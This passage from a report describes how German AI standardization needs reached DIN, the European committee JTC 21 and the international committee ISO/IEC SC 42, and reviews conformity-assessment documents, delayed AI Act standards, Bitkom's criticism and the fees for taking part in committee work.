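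DIN SPEC 92006 lists DIN SPEC 92005 among its references, so at least one later group drew on it. DIN SPEC 92005 probably also has an international successor in ISO/IEC TS 25223, a technical specification on uncertainty in AI systems that ISO/IEC registered as a project in August 2024. The project's scope is very similar, including the terminology, the overview of methods and the selected applications, but it covers AI systems in general rather than only machine learning. Fraunhofer IESE has worked on both documents, which makes a direct link likely, although the project's entry does not mention the DIN SPEC.

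The evidence for the others is weaker. Between October and December 2024, DIN renamed the driving data project "DIN SAE SPEC", which suggests a partnership with SAE, an international association of vehicle engineers. DIN also planned to present the two safe.trAIn specifications to the European committee for electrical and electronic applications in railways, but this would not commit the committee to using them.

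## How the needs reached German, European and international committees

A standardization need leads to a standard only if a committee takes it up. For general AI topics, that is usually the joint committee, Germany's mirror committee for AI. A mirror committee decides its country's position on the work of a European or international committee and sends delegates to that committee. The joint committee mirrors both SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and JTC 21, the AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

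Few of these needs are likely to lead to a purely German standard. DIN's IT standards committee, which includes the joint committee, gives international work the highest priority, according to its annual report for 2025. It supports European projects where there is a proven European need, and it writes national standards mainly to prepare international proposals.

The usual route therefore starts with German experts bringing the need into SC 42, which develops an international standard. JTC 21 can then adopt that standard for Europe, and DIN publishes the German edition. One example is DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, whose prefix marks the German, European and international levels. DIN lists it as a measure under the roadmap's sixth recommendation. At each step, other countries can change the text or vote against it. Danish Standards, rather than a German body, provides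 JTC 21's secretariat.

### The joint committee and its working groups

In 2024, DIN and DKE set up four working groups under the joint committee because there were many projects and the experts had very different interests. The groups now discuss all the projects, while the joint committee prepares for the plenary meetings of SC 42 and JTC 21 and deals with general questions of standards policy.

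| German group | What it follows in SC 42 | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Plenary meetings and SC 42's own standardization roadmap | 8 |
| Foundations and conformity | Basic standards, conformity assessment schemes | 11 |
| Data | Data | 8 |
| Trustworthiness | Trustworthiness, testing of AI-based systems | 9 |
| Applications | Use cases, computational methods, sustainability, links to IT security | 7 |

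The German groups match SC 42's structure, so DIN assigns JTC 21's projects to them individually. The foundations and conformity group handles the European projects on quality management and conformity assessment, which may be why it met more often than the other groups.

Some subjects go to other committees. A new DIN committee on AI in medicine follows SC 42's joint work with ISO's health informatics committee, and the new group on language processing follows its work with ISO's committee on language and terminology. A DKE group covers functional safety, meaning whether safety functions work when something fails. DIN also lists a new committee on AI in non-destructive testing. The third recommendation went to an existing ergonomics committee.

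Even when a need goes to specialists, the work listed for it may not match it closely. The medical recommendation, for example, asks for conformity assessment of AI systems that continue to learn, but one of the measures DIN lists for it is ISO/DIS 18374, a dentistry draft on data annotation and processing.

New AI work also reaches DIN without the roadmap. In June 2025, DIN founded a committee on resource-efficient software and AI, which is preparing a standard on accounting for the resources that software and AI applications use. DIN traces the committee to a national consultation linked to ISO, although its work closely fits the roadmap's sixth recommendation, on efficient and sustainable AI systems.

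### Three documents on conformity assessment

Three documents come close to the second edition's first recommendation, a cross-sector certification programme, but none of them is such a programme.

**ISO/IEC 42006** is the only standard DIN listed under this recommendation in December 2024. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organization uses to control its AI work. ISO and IEC published it in 2025, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

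A certificate for a management system covers the organization, not each of its products. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor could confirm that the company has a sound process for finding and correcting bias, but the certificate would not show how the software treats older applicants.

**CEN/CLC/TR 17894** is a European technical report that reviews existing conformity assessment methods and looks for gaps. Work on it began on 17 June 2022, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. CEN approved it on 25 November 2024 and published it that December, a year after the due date. The published text (CEN-CENELEC, 2024) covers testing, inspection, validation and certification, and the international standard that governs each. For third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems, it identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify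 products, processes and services, as the preferred standard and outlines what certification under it could look like.

The report gives certifiers a useful overview but no test criteria that a system could pass or fail. It also uses the AI Act as it stood in February 2024, before the law was final. ISO/IEC 42006 seems an odd choice as the main measure for the first recommendation, because it concerns management systems and the report favors product certification.

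The AI conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285, is meant to become a full European standard. According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, the standard sets out procedures for checking an AI system against all the requirements of the AI Act. The Act's two main procedures are internal control, in which the provider checks its own system, and assessment involving a notified body, an outside organization that a government has designated for the task.

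DIN has two project entries for the framework. The first, for prEN 18285, has a start date of 16 October 2024, the day the European project was approved, according to Genorma's *AI Conformity assessment framework*. The second has a start date of 3 December 2024 and a provisional "DIN EN" number. Both list the European work item number JT021038 and the same German and European working groups, so the second is almost certainly the German adoption of the same text, and the two should count as one standard. DIN still listed it as planned in November 2026.

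The framework's intended readers have changed. When the project was newly approved, its scope, as given by Genorma and StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, was mainly for organizations that develop and run certification schemes. The scope in DIN's first entry is for providers of high-risk systems. This change makes the framework more useful for complying with the Act but takes it further from what the roadmap requested. For example, the company with the job applicant software would normally use internal control, which does not end in an independent certificate.

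The closest match may be ISO/IEC 42007, which SC 42 was still developing in July 2026. It will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Someone would still have to build and fund a scheme and choose its tests.

### Testing the claim of influence

DIN lists these and other documents as measures to implement the roadmap. This listing could mean that the work began because of the roadmap, that work already under way changed because of it, or only that the documents cover the same subjects as the roadmap.

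Start dates can show that the roadmap did not start a project. The roadmap's second edition came out in December 2022, so it did not start TR 17894, which had begun six months earlier. It also cannot have started or changed VDE-AR-E 2842-61-2, the application rule that DIN lists under mobility, because VDE published it in June 2021.

The case of TR 17894 is less clear. Work on it continued for another two years after the roadmap's second edition appeared, which left plenty of time for German comments. The first edition's call for a "Trusted AI" certification programme could also have encouraged German experts to support the project, but neither DIN's project entry nor the published text confirms this.

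The conformity assessment framework began almost two years after the roadmap's second edition, so the roadmap could have prompted it. Another obvious cause is the European Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, which covers conformity assessment. The framework would probably exist without the German roadmap. In December 2024, DIN did not list the framework under any of the roadmap's recommendations.

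A project proposal from DIN or DKE that cites a numbered need would be good evidence of influence. So would a German comment on a draft, if the wording before and after showed that the committee had accepted it. Minutes that record the reason for a change would be better evidence.

No such proposal or comment has been found. The section on the joint committee in DIN's 2025 annual report lists meetings, chairs and responsibilities but no German proposal that changed a text. The evidence that Germans hold leading positions is stronger. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports experts in standards work, lists Christian Grafenauer from Germany as convenor for EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act. A convenor leads the drafting group and can influence its work, but the position does not show which wording came from Germany or whether any of it came from the roadmap.

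The evidence for a link to the roadmap is strongest for ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, and ISO/IEC TS 25223, on uncertainty, but even there the link is inferred from dates, people and subject matter.

Germany may still have had influence despite the lack of evidence, because much of the process is closed to outsiders. According to AI Standards Hub, tracking the AI Act standards used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. A European Ombudsman document records that a complainant raised the transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21 with the Commission. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

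### The delayed standards for the AI Act

JTC 21's standards matter most to companies because they can become harmonised standards for the AI Act. They were due in August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

According to DIN, the experts had great difficulty reaching consensus, which made the Commission's deadline unattainable. Other European standards work advanced in 2025. DIN reported good progress on standards for digital product passports, despite controversial discussions, and the first drafts of standards for the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products came out that year, so the amount of European work alone does not explain the delay.

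In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure allows them to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote on a draft, has a positive result. Skipping the final vote also removes a chance to object to changes made after the enquiry.

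By July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development. Most of the published ones do not help a provider prove compliance with the Act. These are the main standards that should:

| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited by the EU in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
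| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft available in July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still planned in November 2026 |

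EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process. DIN published the German draft on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. As of early December, it appears to be the only AI Act standard cited there.

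EN 18286 mainly helps providers of high-risk systems meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. They still have no harmonised standard for the Act's requirements on data, human oversight or cybersecurity, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment's preamble mentions the delay in preparing standards (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). For systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and law enforcement, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).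 For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from August 2028.

JTC 21 therefore has a year left before the first of these dates. Companies need part of that year to apply the standards, so JTC 21 needs to finish them sooner.

### Bitkom's criticism of the drafts

Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,200 digital companies, criticized both the pace and the content of the work in 2025. Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* warns that the standards could prove unusable in practice, because many of the projects are too detailed and are "homegrown European standards" that don't fit international ones. It makes four demands:

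1. Postpone the duties for high-risk systems by at least 24 months.
2. Build on established standards wherever possible, such as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 31000 for risk management, instead of inventing special versions for AI.
3. Base the conformity assessment standard entirely on the documents of CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment.
4. Cut the number of projects and cover only what the Act requires.

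The second demand matters most in practice. Bitkom notes that 1.25 million sites worldwide already have ISO 9001 certification. If a company can add a few AI requirements to the quality management system it already runs, it saves money and can use the same system outside Europe. The demand is also close to DIN's policy of putting international work first.

European standards need at least some requirements of their own, because ISO 31000 deals with risks to an organization's objectives, while the AI Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage risks to its objectives well and still treat job applicants unfairly, as long as this did not hurt its business. According to the European trade union confederation ETUC (2024), JTC 21 had already declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

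Bitkom has since got part of what it wanted. The EU postponed the duties, but by less than 24 months. TR 17894 relies heavily on CASCO's documents, but it is not yet clear whether prEN 18285 will rely on them entirely. JTC 21 published a quality management standard specifically for the AI Act, which Bitkom had argued against. JTC 21 still had 35 documents in development in July 2026, which suggests that it has not cut its programme drastically.

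### Who pays for committee work

DIN earns most of its money by selling standards, other publications and services. Companies and public bodies also contribute money to particular projects. DIN has been changing this funding model, and its IT committee could not close a funding gap in 2025. Its steering committee considered giving up the secretariat of the European cybersecurity committee, JTC 13. DIN then raised the problem in the German Strategy Forum for Standardization and obtained more money.

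Experts also have to pay to take part. The fee for 2026 is 1,350 euros plus 7% VAT for each seat on a committee or working group. A company with seats on the joint committee and all four of its working groups would pay 6,750 euros a year before tax, and would also have to cover its experts' time and travel. That is a minor expense for a large manufacturer but could easily put off a start-up or a small charity.

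Public authorities, university professors and staff of public research institutes pay nothing, under agreements between DIN and the federal government. DIN's annual report mentions no exemption for small companies or civil society groups, although DIN had asked politicians for money to support both groups.

The fee also affects influence abroad, because only active members of a German mirror committee can become delegates to the European or international one. Committees normally have no more than 21 members and decide who joins. An interested expert may be able to attend one or two meetings as a guest before joining.
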